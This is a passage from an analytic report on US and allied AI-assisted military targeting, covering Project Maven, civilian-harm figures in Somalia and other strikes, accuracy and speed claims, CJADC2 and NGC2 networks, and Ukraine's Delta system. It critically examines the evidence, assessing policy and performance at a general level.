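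In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. That year employees of Google, which supplied some of the algorithms, protested against the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Another firm kept Google's algorithms running after the contract ended in 2019, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

### Two strikes in Syria and Iraq

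In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two of the three men in the vehicle died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

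If Barakat's account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, but the strike was still a mistake. A detection of that kind cannot show who is inside a vehicle or where they are going. Somebody had to judge that the vehicle was a threat, probably within moments and in the middle of a raid. A less sensitive model might have missed the men, as the human observers had, and they might not have been struck.

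In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

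A military spokesperson first told the investigators there was no indication that anyone had used AI in targeting that strike, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the 85 Moore had described. If the military can't tell which strikes relied on the software, it can't calculate how often those strikes go wrong or compare them with other strikes.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

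Shabibi tried to work around this gap by comparing civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. The analysis uses Airwars' record of alleged US strikes there, which goes back to 2007, to compare the two years up to December 2017 with the two years that followed. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes the version in The Intercept. The last row shows deaths per strike.

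| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths are attributable to the rise in strikes, and the other 19 to the rise in deaths per strike. With numbers this small, one or two strikes that killed many civilians could account for much of the rise in deaths per strike.

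Maven was meant partly to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the rise in strikes. But other changes could also explain the rise. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more. Strikes had already surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven reached Baledogle.

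The December dividing line therefore doesn't match either change well. The "before" period includes several months under the looser rules, and the "after" period begins while operators had the software unplugged. The software therefore did not cause the rise in strikes and deaths in those first weeks or months.

The counts are also uncertain because Airwars relies heavily on local reports and other forces carry out strikes in Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria could attribute some of their strikes to the United States. It also acknowledges that US strikes could be attributed to others, since Washington has a history of passing off covert strikes as somebody else's.

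Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a running tally, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair. The two minimums in the Maven comparison total 104 over four years, more than the tally's minimum for the whole campaign. The comparison probably includes incidents with weaker evidence, unless Airwars has since revised its records.

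US forces admit to only five civilian deaths in the same campaign. Part of the gap may come from whom the military counts as a civilian. The Intercept (2020) reported that relaxed targeting standards could lead the military to count more of the civilians it killed as combatants.

Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reading of the figures and counters the common claim that AI makes strikes more precise. The figures do not show that Maven increased harm either, and Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. A proper test would compare strikes with and without the software under the same rules of engagement, but Central Command says it does not have the records this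 would require.

### Scarlet Dragon

Early users saw Maven's detections inside whatever video software they already had. Cukor wanted one display for all the intelligence and had hoped Google would build it. After Google withdrew, he turned to Palantir, which developed a pilot over about six months in competition with other companies. The pilot became the Maven Smart System.

The system took shape in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters whose units deploy at short notice. In late 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank in the open at the corps' base in North Carolina. The system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Brigadier General John Cogbill said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* that passing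 the target took 743 minutes in that exercise and less than one minute by 2024.

Cogbill did not say how much of the 743 minutes each step took. But a tank in the open is among the easiest targets to recognize, and a computer can search an image in far less than 12 hours. Most of the time saved therefore probably came from better connections between the satellite data, the headquarters and the missile unit, not from a better model. The Pentagon's effort to connect its networks more widely has been much slower.

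*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps improved the system in cycles of about 90 days. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the officer in charge, set goals for each cycle instead of fixed technical requirements. A contractor, ECS Federal, recruited companies to meet those goals and sometimes gave two companies the same task to see whose approach worked better. Another firm tested the software continuously. Soldiers then used the new version in an exercise, starting with simulations and working up to live fire at practice targets, and their complaints shaped the next cycle.

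Palantir's engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises and accompanied the corps on deployments abroad. They taught people to use the software and noted what frustrated them. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps at the start, judged progress by how efficiently the staff could target, not by whether the developers had met software milestones. The designers of Aegis had much less contact with its users.

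This arrangement helped with faults in the models as well as the screens. When a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, they had learned to question their system, and at other times they switched algorithms off.

Such a drop is easier to notice in an exercise, however, because the organisers know where they put the targets and can soon spot a missed tank or a false alarm. In a war, nobody may ever find out that the software missed a tank, and the first sign of a false alarm may be a report of dead civilians.

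Probasco's evidence comes from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who worked on the system, and from a visit to one exercise in June 2023. Probasco chose to study a success, so the study does not show how often the same methods fail elsewhere. These methods may also be hard to extend. Some companies worked on Maven at a loss, and the system and its related tools had about 20,000 users by May 2025, too many for an engineer to work beside each one.

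### What the user sees

Suppose that a missile launcher leaves a warehouse and a staff using the Maven Smart System has to deal with it. CSIS's account, which draws on Pentagon demonstrations and Palantir's documents, suggests the following sequence:

- **Combine the data.** The screen shows one map that brings together drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and reports on friendly forces. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
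- **Detect.** A computer vision model finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it.
- **Validate.** An analyst looks at the box and accepts or rejects the label.
- **Match a weapon.** The software proposes aircraft or artillery and ranks them. The user can compare the time each would need to strike, its distance from the target and its fuel.
- **Order.** The request passes through the chain of command for approval, and the order then goes to the chosen unit.
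- **Assess.** Staff watch the result through the same feeds and store the damage assessment in the system.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Copying coordinates from one screen to another is slow and error-prone, so combining the steps can make a strike more accurate as well as faster.

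A shared map can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. Friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones appear in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If the map's database lists a school as a barracks, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander will presumably all see it without the blue outline.

Much therefore depends on how well people validate the AI's labels. CSIS argues that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor" because people can review the labels quickly and easily, but a quick review can miss errors. One officer described to Manson how he rapidly agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The model may have been accurate, or the officer may have stopped looking. Only a record of how many accepted labels were wrong could show which was true.

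### Did 20 people match 2,000?

In the best-known claim about the system, Probasco writes that the corps showed that, with about 20 people, it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000 people.

Others have since repeated the claim or made a stronger one. Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers had managed the same workload. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency runs Maven's image analysis, said the team could "match and even exceed" the earlier cell. In 2026, CSIS quoted Probasco's version as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. Most of these accounts rely on the same comparison, so they add little independent evidence.

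Probasco does not specify what "performance" meant. It could be the time needed to handle one target, the number handled in a day, or the share handled correctly. The distinction matters because a team that processes only ten practice targets, each as quickly as the 2003 cell processed its own, has matched that cell's speed but not its workload. It is also unclear who made the count, though it probably came from the corps or people who worked with it, who had reason to be proud of the result.

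The conditions also differed. In 2003 the targets were spread across a country at war, the enemy was trying to hide them, and a mistake could kill civilians or allied troops, whereas Scarlet Dragon used simulated and practice targets in exercises that the staff had planned. The figure of 20 also appears to exclude the engineers working beside the soldiers, the 21 or more companies that worked on the software, and the people who labelled its training images. It is unknown whether the figure of 2,000 includes comparable support staff.

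Satellites, networks and computers had also improved over two decades. A fair test of the AI would give two teams the same modern equipment and the same targets, and switch off the algorithms for one team. Even without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that the Maven Smart System saves a great deal of labour, since the process it replaced was largely manual. But the hundredfold figure does not show how much labour it saves, or whether the savings come from the models or the shared screen.

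An official at Whitworth's agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. GZERO Media (2026) describes the 1,000 as the number of targets the system could process. These are different claims, because hitting 1,000 targets also takes enough aircraft, crews and bombs.

### How accurate were the models?

The public figures on accuracy are old and describe several generations of software.

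| Setting | Reported accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First models, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Early detections in Somalia | Less than half correct | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

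These percentages may not measure the same thing. A model can be judged by the share of its alerts that are correct or by the share of real objects it finds, and improving one often worsens the other. The Somalia figure refers to alerts. The 60 per cent figure is how often Maven "successfully identified objects", which could mean either.

The 2024 tests also left out of the comparison the system's main advantage, which is that it can scan far more video than analysts have time to watch. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in a day's video and analysts can watch a tenth of it. If they spot 84 per cent of the vehicles in the video they watch, they find about 84. A model that scans all the video and spots 60 per cent finds 600. A commander may therefore sensibly want a model that misses a larger share of vehicles than an analyst does. But if half of the model's alerts are false, the analysts have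 1,200 alerts to check.

The software was trained largely on images of deserts and was also less accurate in other surroundings. According to Airwars, accuracy could drop below 30 per cent even in desert such as western Iraq when the weather changed the landscape. Some of the February 2024 strikes were in western Iraq, but nobody has published the software's accuracy for that night.

All these scores are old, and computer vision has advanced since. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the system had by all accounts improved dramatically, but gave no new recognition score. Most later public figures cover the number of users and the speed of the process, which don't show whether, or by how much, recognition has improved from 60 per cent. Whitworth, for example, said in 2025 that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise.

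### Why the whole process speeds up less than its parts

Speed figures also need care, because they often describe only one step. In a hypothetical case, a target takes 120 minutes to go from detection to approval, with staff spending 100 minutes moving data between systems and 20 reviewing the evidence. If new software cuts the 100 minutes to one and the review still takes 20, moving data becomes 100 times faster, but the whole process becomes less than six times faster.

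The process now takes 21 minutes, so making one step 100 times faster has made the whole only about 5.7 times faster (120 divided by 21). Even if the data moved instantly, the gain would be sixfold, because the 20-minute review would remain. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The same caution applies to Scarlet Dragon, where the fall from 743 minutes to under one refers to the time taken to pass a target and may not include legal review or a commander's decision.

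Once the data moves quickly, almost any further gain in speed has to come from the review. To make the original process ten times faster, the staff would have to finish in 12 minutes, which leaves 11 for a review that used to take 20. They could achieve the same speedup with a better model that sends fewer false alerts, with a better screen that puts the evidence in one place, or by checking less.

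Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike one. Whitworth and Probasco both present this as a goal, though Airwars has described it as something Maven can already do. A cell of 20 people working at that rate, and doing nothing else, would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If a decision needed an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, each could spend an average of 24 seconds on it.

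## Attempts to connect command networks and data, 2019–2026

The Maven Smart System brought together the data and staff inside individual headquarters. Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to link all its forces in a similar way, so that, for example, a Navy ship could fire at a target that an Air Force drone had found. It called this effort Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). In 2023 it added "Combined", the military word for working with allies, making it CJADC2.

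CJADC2 is a concept, not a system to buy, so the armed services and the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport) must each make their own systems exchange data. Until they do, analysts will keep copying much of that data between screens by hand. The Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.4 billion for the effort in fiscal 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed progress in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). The original aim was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard this as unrealistic and unhelpful.

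GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending or measure progress. A team from across the department had been writing strategies, plans and technical designs since 2020, and in October 2024 it listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. But officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed, and GAO listed separate data-sharing projects at eight of the 11 commands.

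Units also had no good way to learn from each other. Central Command credited methods from one Pentagon experiment with a tenfold rise in the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day. The XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs the Scarlet Dragon exercises, produced 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment. Its officials said others would struggle to copy this because nobody had formally written down the method. They also reported processing 55 targets a day in a real operation, and thought better AI might one day raise this to 5,000. The figure of 55 is a useful check on claims of 1,000 a day, although a shortage of targets could have kept it down.

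Nobody was in charge of removing the biggest obstacles. Officials classify data so highly that other users cannot see it, contractors' proprietary interfaces make systems hard to connect, and intelligence agencies use different data standards from the military's. The leaders of CJADC2 told GAO that such problems were beyond their purview. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the third, on a framework, but GAO still lists all three as open.

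None of these obstacles concerns the accuracy of an AI model, partly because Congress asked GAO to review how the Pentagon was running the effort rather than how well its software performed.

### The air tasking cycle, hour by hour

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked more closely at what software could do in one process, the 72-hour cycle that produces each day's air tasking order. The Air Force's timeline for this cycle dates from the Vietnam War. Its stages overlap, and the third contains two different jobs.

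| Hours before flying starts | Work | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into objectives for the air forces | Outside the study |
| 60 to 36 | Develop, nominate and rank targets | Keep the evidence and the target list in one place, and produce briefing slides |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons and plan each mission | Gather the facts, while people still do the planning |
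| 48 to 18 | Assign aircraft, crews and tankers, and schedule them | Produce most of the schedule |
| 18 to 12 | Write the tasking order and supporting instructions | Generate the documents for people to review |

Staff work on the target list mostly in spreadsheets and slides. Different classification rules and poor communications often force headquarters to edit separate copies. If staff move a building from the target list to the no-strike list because of new intelligence, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single current list would reduce this risk to civilians and save time.

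Scheduling is the job best suited to automation. Moving one aircraft to a new target also affects its tanker, its escort and the target it was going to hit, and each of those changes causes others. Planners rarely have time to work through them all, so it is hard to add targets after the list closes 36 hours before flying. Parcel companies such as FedEx and UPS solve a similar problem every day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that scheduling, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, could take a few hours, including human review.

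The parcel comparison makes the software look somewhat easier than it is. An air planner must allow for moving defences and lost aircraft, and losing one tanker can ground several missions. The estimate of 12 to 18 hours comes from a 2005 dissertation, but the Air Force's 2024 manual describes much the same timeline.

Even if the software works perfectly, Amdahl's law limits how much it can speed up the cycle. It could help with the stages from 60 to 12 hours before flying, which take up 48 of the cycle's 72 hours. If those stages took no time, 24 hours would remain: 12 to set objectives and 12 between the tasking order and the first flights. The cycle would be three times as fast at most, unless commanders also shortened the remaining steps. The real gain would be smaller because people would still choose weapons and review the plan.

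### Why the planner can't see pilots' qualifications

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give an example of what would stop such a tool from working. A target requires four long-range cruise missiles that only specially qualified pilots may use. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. It has no record of whether the pilots are qualified, because the squadron keeps that information itself, so somebody has to contact the squadron and ask.

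A better scheduling algorithm can't infer a qualification that nobody has entered. Planners face similar questions about whether a squadron has spare fuel tanks or which missiles a ship can still fire when half its launch cells are broken. Units tend to treat these details as local administration. Record keepers also worry that outsiders will misread the records or find mistakes in them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these worries reasonable, but want the record keepers to help connect the data instead of withholding it.

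The Pentagon's 2006 defence review already called for common data standards. The forces have since become much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of their units, but have made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, lorries, repair parts and crew qualifications. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to maintain catalogues of their data and how to access it. Eight months later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department was still "not good at" understanding its entire data architecture (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

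Artillery units already report their ammunition to higher headquarters, but those reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Connecting the records will not correct them, and software that used them would produce bad delivery plans faster. A practical test of this may come soon, because the Army awarded Palantir $48.1 million to modernise ammunition management (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*).

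### Cheaper prediction, and what becomes more valuable

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a general explanation for why data becomes the obstacle. They treat machine learning as an inexpensive way to make predictions, which means using available information to fill in what is missing. For example, a model makes a prediction when it labels a shape as a missile launcher. A decision also requires data to predict from, judgement about which outcomes matter and how much, and the ability to act.

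Economists call two goods complements when a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other, as with cars and petrol. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that data and judgement complement prediction in the same way, so an armed force that can make predictions more easily gains more from good records and from people who are clear about what they want to achieve.

Two commanders with the same prediction can make different decisions because they judge the harm of each possible error differently. Leaving aside the legal rules on identification, suppose a model correctly gives an 80 per cent chance that a vehicle is a launcher. A commander who considers hitting a harmless lorry twice as bad as letting a launcher escape should fire, because the chance is above two in three. One who considers it five times as bad should hold fire, because the chance would have to be above five in six, or about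 83 per cent. A more precise prediction would not help them decide which ratio to use.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that automation suits tasks with good data and clear goals, such as routine administration. Machines can assist people when the data is good but the goals are hard to settle. The two warn of "premature automation" when the goals are clear but the data is poor. Air scheduling currently fits that description, because the goal is fairly clear but many records are missing. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack data and command systems, and armed forces that adopt AI to become more complicated organisations.

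Prediction and judgement may be harder to separate than this suggests. A model can learn from a commander's past decisions which strikes that commander would approve, and a language model that drafts a plan has to trade some aims against others. A person can still reject the result, but much of the judgement then consists of checking the machine's version. AI can also make data easier to gather and use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a cycle in which better tools take in more sources, and the added data makes the tools more useful. A language model might read thousands of squadron spreadsheets that nobody has time to convert by hand, although someone would still have to grant it access.

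Armed forces may neglect human judgement even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that it has become more valuable and makes AI useful in war. Fast software can lead commanders to cut the staff and time available for difficult decisions, a risk that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also identify. The Army did something similar when it reduced the training of Patriot crews after 1991.

### Next Generation Command and Control

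The Army is trying to replace its older command software and networks with a platform called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The platform has four layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The transport layer carries data by satellite and other links, and the infrastructure layer supplies computing power near the front. The data layer combines information from different systems, and the application layer gives soldiers tools for tasks such as planning, flying drones and tracking friendly forces.

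In July 2025 the Army chose a team led by the defence technology company Anduril to build a prototype, and a second team under Lockheed Martin later equipped another division. In its own account of a live-fire exercise, Anduril said in September 2025 that artillery crews with its software had fired "digitally in seconds" while a crew with the old system struggled with delays.

Earlier the same month, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, had rated the prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, regardless of security clearance, and that the system did not log what users did. The Army had not assessed the security of some applications from other companies. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more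 each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy could gain lasting, undetected access.

Old, separate systems make it hard for a planner to find a pilot's qualifications, but they also limit how much one careless or disloyal user can see. A force that connects these systems has to rebuild those limits in software. Access logs also matter for targeting, because without them investigators can't establish who saw which evidence before a mistaken strike.

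Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said the problems were already fixed. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which could be true even if the prototype as a whole was insecure. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had mitigated several of the risks. In the memo, Chiulli had also criticised "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight, which is harder to fix with a software update.

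By the summer of 2026 the Army was scanning applications before adding them and while they were in use. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that monitoring tools isolated one application after it behaved unusually in a test. This suggests that the tools can catch some problems, but doesn't show how many they miss.

The Army invited Axios reporters to a large exercise in the Mojave Desert to watch a division use NGC2 in a mock battle. Troops using the system have had problems that a test of the AI alone would miss. At the exercise, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of poor connections, and others kept maps on whiteboards while they learned to use their tablets. An earlier version had made troops type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, until commanders got the companies to change it. Lawrence adds that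 some of the hardware worked poorly in the heat.

The Army is now introducing NGC2 in pieces. III Armored Corps has started to receive only the transport and infrastructure layers, while I Corps, which covers the Pacific, was due to begin receiving all four layers in October 2026. Its commander told reporters that the pace depended on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Ceder puts the Army's fiscal 2027 request at $904 million and Axios puts it at $4 billion, possibly because the figures cover different things.

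### Making Maven permanent

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. That status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Feinberg also asked for a plan to speed up CJADC2, and that the plan could include moving Maven into a new CJADC2 office.

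Every combatant command already used Maven, and the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. Harper reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, partly because of the war with Iran.

Feinberg argued that Maven's new status would bring stable funding, rigorous testing and clear responsibility for the system's performance. Probasco told DefenseScoop that it would also push the armed services to organise training and maintenance, which they had neglected while Maven was informal. The Army was developing a standard eight-hour course for operators because units were receiving the software so quickly, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. Operators may be able to learn the interface in eight hours, but they probably need longer to learn to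 recognise when the software is wrong.

A single platform also lets a correction reach everyone at once, but an outage or successful cyberattack could affect a large part of the military. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that one former senior defence official suspected the rushed transition had left security flaws.

Dependence on Palantir is another concern. Once staffs have built their workflows in one company's software and connected other systems to it, changing supplier means redoing much of that work and retraining thousands of people. The company can then charge more or improve its product more slowly. Officials from several organisations had already told GAO that they feared such dependence, because Pentagon experiments relied on one contractor's AI software. The former official told DefenseScoop that making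 Maven the main command platform "would lock them in for a decade".

Maven grew quickly because it had few formal rules, which let soldiers and engineers change it as they went. Probasco worries that permanent status could end that and hurt innovation. But a system with 100,000 users needs more testing than an experiment in one corps did, and careful testing takes time.

NGC2 suggests an alternative in which many companies build applications on shared data. It includes more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, and the Army awarded nine companies another $93.6 million for applications in October 2026, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). More suppliers mean more code to check, and outside applications were one of the weaknesses in the 2025 memo. The Army also still depends on a few companies for the data layer, which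 Anduril leads with software from Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

The case for shared data is therefore stronger than the case for a single supplier. If the Pentagon controlled the data formats and the interfaces between systems, it could keep much of the benefit of shared data and still let another company take over part of the work. GAO found that proprietary interfaces were still making such handovers difficult in 2025, although officials said they were making progress.

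### Poland's purchase

Allies are also buying Maven. In November 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland had signed a contract for the software. Using the same software should make it easier for Polish and American staffs to work together, but Poland will depend on a foreign company for part of its command system.

The purchase does not by itself give Poland access to American data. US officials mark some intelligence as not releasable to any foreign national, and GAO found that such markings are difficult to change even when they are too strict. Allies also need agreements to share data with each other. The United States may share data with both Australia and Japan, for instance, but it cannot put the two countries on the same network unless they have agreed to share with each other.

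Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that AI could apply the release rules automatically and produce a suitable version of the air tasking order for each ally. That would save staff a lot of editing. But if an official has marked a record too strictly, the software will keep withholding it until someone with the authority changes the marking.

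## AI targeting in Ukraine and Gaza, 2022–2026

Ukraine already has much of what the Pentagon wants from CJADC2. US Army secretary Daniel Driscoll told the Senate in May 2026 that Ukraine's Delta software joined every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network, and added, "Ours does not" (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026, *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*). Delta grew out of a map on which soldiers mark what they see at the front. Israel's best-known systems, the Gospel and Lavender, search surveillance data from Gaza for buildings and people to attack. Outsiders know much less about these systems than about Delta, and most of the detail comes from anonymous officers whose account the Israeli military rejects.

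### How a sighting becomes a strike in Ukraine

In 2014 a group of volunteers flew reconnaissance drones for Ukrainian artillery in the east of the country. The drones found targets, but each location reached the guns through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often left before the guns could fire. The volunteers built a shared digital map to solve this. One of them told Méheut and Konovalova that the army resisted it for years and kept using paper maps and radios. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence took over the software in 2023 and announced its use at all levels of command in August 2025.

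James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes the current targeting process in an article for the Modern War Institute. Drone crews stream video into Vezha, a part of Delta where an operator in another unit may have 30 feeds on screen. Avengers, a computer vision platform, scans the video and flags a probable vehicle. A person checks the flag, labels the object only as precisely as the picture allows (perhaps "howitzer" or just "unknown") and publishes it to the map. If the vehicle is in a unit's area and the unit's commander already has authority to strike, the unit can attack at once.

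Each entry records the image, coordinates, time and name or handle of whoever reported the sighting, so a strike team that doubts whether a vehicle is still there can ask the crew that saw it. Andreasen writes that American soldiers still pass on such sightings by voice call and screenshot.

Target Hub, another part of Delta, manages target assignments. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, explains that it shows which targets somebody is already dealing with, so that two units don't attack the same one. Méheut and Konovalova saw a target assigned in a similar way at a command post. The software framed a running Russian soldier in red, a duty officer entered the coordinates, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

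Ukrainian gunners also use two older programs, Kropyva and GIS Arta. In Kropyva, a soldier marks an enemy position on a tablet, and the program passes it to nearby guns and coordinates their fire. Cooper compares Kropyva to Uber in *….and now something entirely different…*. GIS Arta sends each request for fire to the nearest available gun, according to *Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 trade-magazine article. New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* adds that this lets batteries fire and move within minutes, before Russian guns can fire back.

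It is uncertain whether these two programs contain any AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that some experts call them "traditional software", and also qualify Driscoll's description of a single network. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, written after almost three years of war, found that Kropyva and Delta shared data but were not fully integrated. Companies are still working on integration. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Ukrainian firm presented KRIP-A, which the firm says combines reconnaissance, command and remote control of howitzers.

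### How much time the software saves

Ukrainian officials and units give very different figures for the time saved, partly because they measure different parts of the process. None of the figures comes from an independent test. The two largest come from Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, and the army's 8th Corps. Myronenko's interview with Business Insider appears on The Lowdown Blog (2025). The 8th Corps tried out Target Hub in combat, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*.

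| What the figure covers | Before | With the software | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a target and relaying the data for a strike | Up to 72 hours | Minutes | Myronenko, on Delta |
| Writing a target report and waiting for a decision | Up to 3 days | Minutes | 8th Corps, on Target Hub |
| From a report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | A battalion chief of staff, on Delta |
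| Responding to a request for fire | 20 minutes | Under 1 minute | *Ukraine Conflict*, on GIS Arta |
| Engaging an unplanned target | About 3 minutes | 1 minute | Cooper, on Kropyva |

The 8th Corps spent most of the three days waiting for a scout's written report to go up the chain of command and an answer to come back. The last three rows leave out most of that wait because they start after somebody has reported the position or asked for fire.

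The one-minute figures probably exclude the shell's flight, which takes 75 seconds over 25 kilometres according to *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, a study by the London defence institute RUSI. RUSI also reports that Russia can complete a targeting cycle in three minutes when its system works, though other cycles take 30 minutes. At their best, the Russians are about as fast as the Ukrainian battalion in the table. Any advantage Ukraine has would be in achieving such times more often.

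Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”* reports that, according to a senior NATO official, Ukrainian crews using their own software needed 50 seconds to prepare a PzH 2000 howitzer for firing, while German and Dutch forces needed 20 minutes. Because the gun is the same, the difference must come from software, procedure and people. But it isn't clear how much comes from the software, because crews at war may skip safety checks that peacetime crews have to make.

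Image recognition can explain little of the time saved in targeting. Ukraine's defence minister put the Avengers system's average detection time at 2.2 seconds, so even instant detection would take only about two seconds off a targeting process of three to five minutes. Better delivery of data can save far more time. In 2026 a few small Ukrainian teams began receiving commercial satellite images directly. According to UNITED24 Media, the companies involved and mission participants said that this direct delivery cut the time to locate and hit targets by up to 90 per cent, although the companies had an interest in reporting a high figure.

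### What computer vision adds

Avengers is more useful for scanning video that nobody has time to watch. It detects 70 per cent of Russian equipment, according to the minister's figures in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (2025). Night detection was still in development at the time. The ministry repeated the 70 per cent figure in August 2026 but gave no false alarm rate, so readers cannot work out how many of the flags that people check are wrong.

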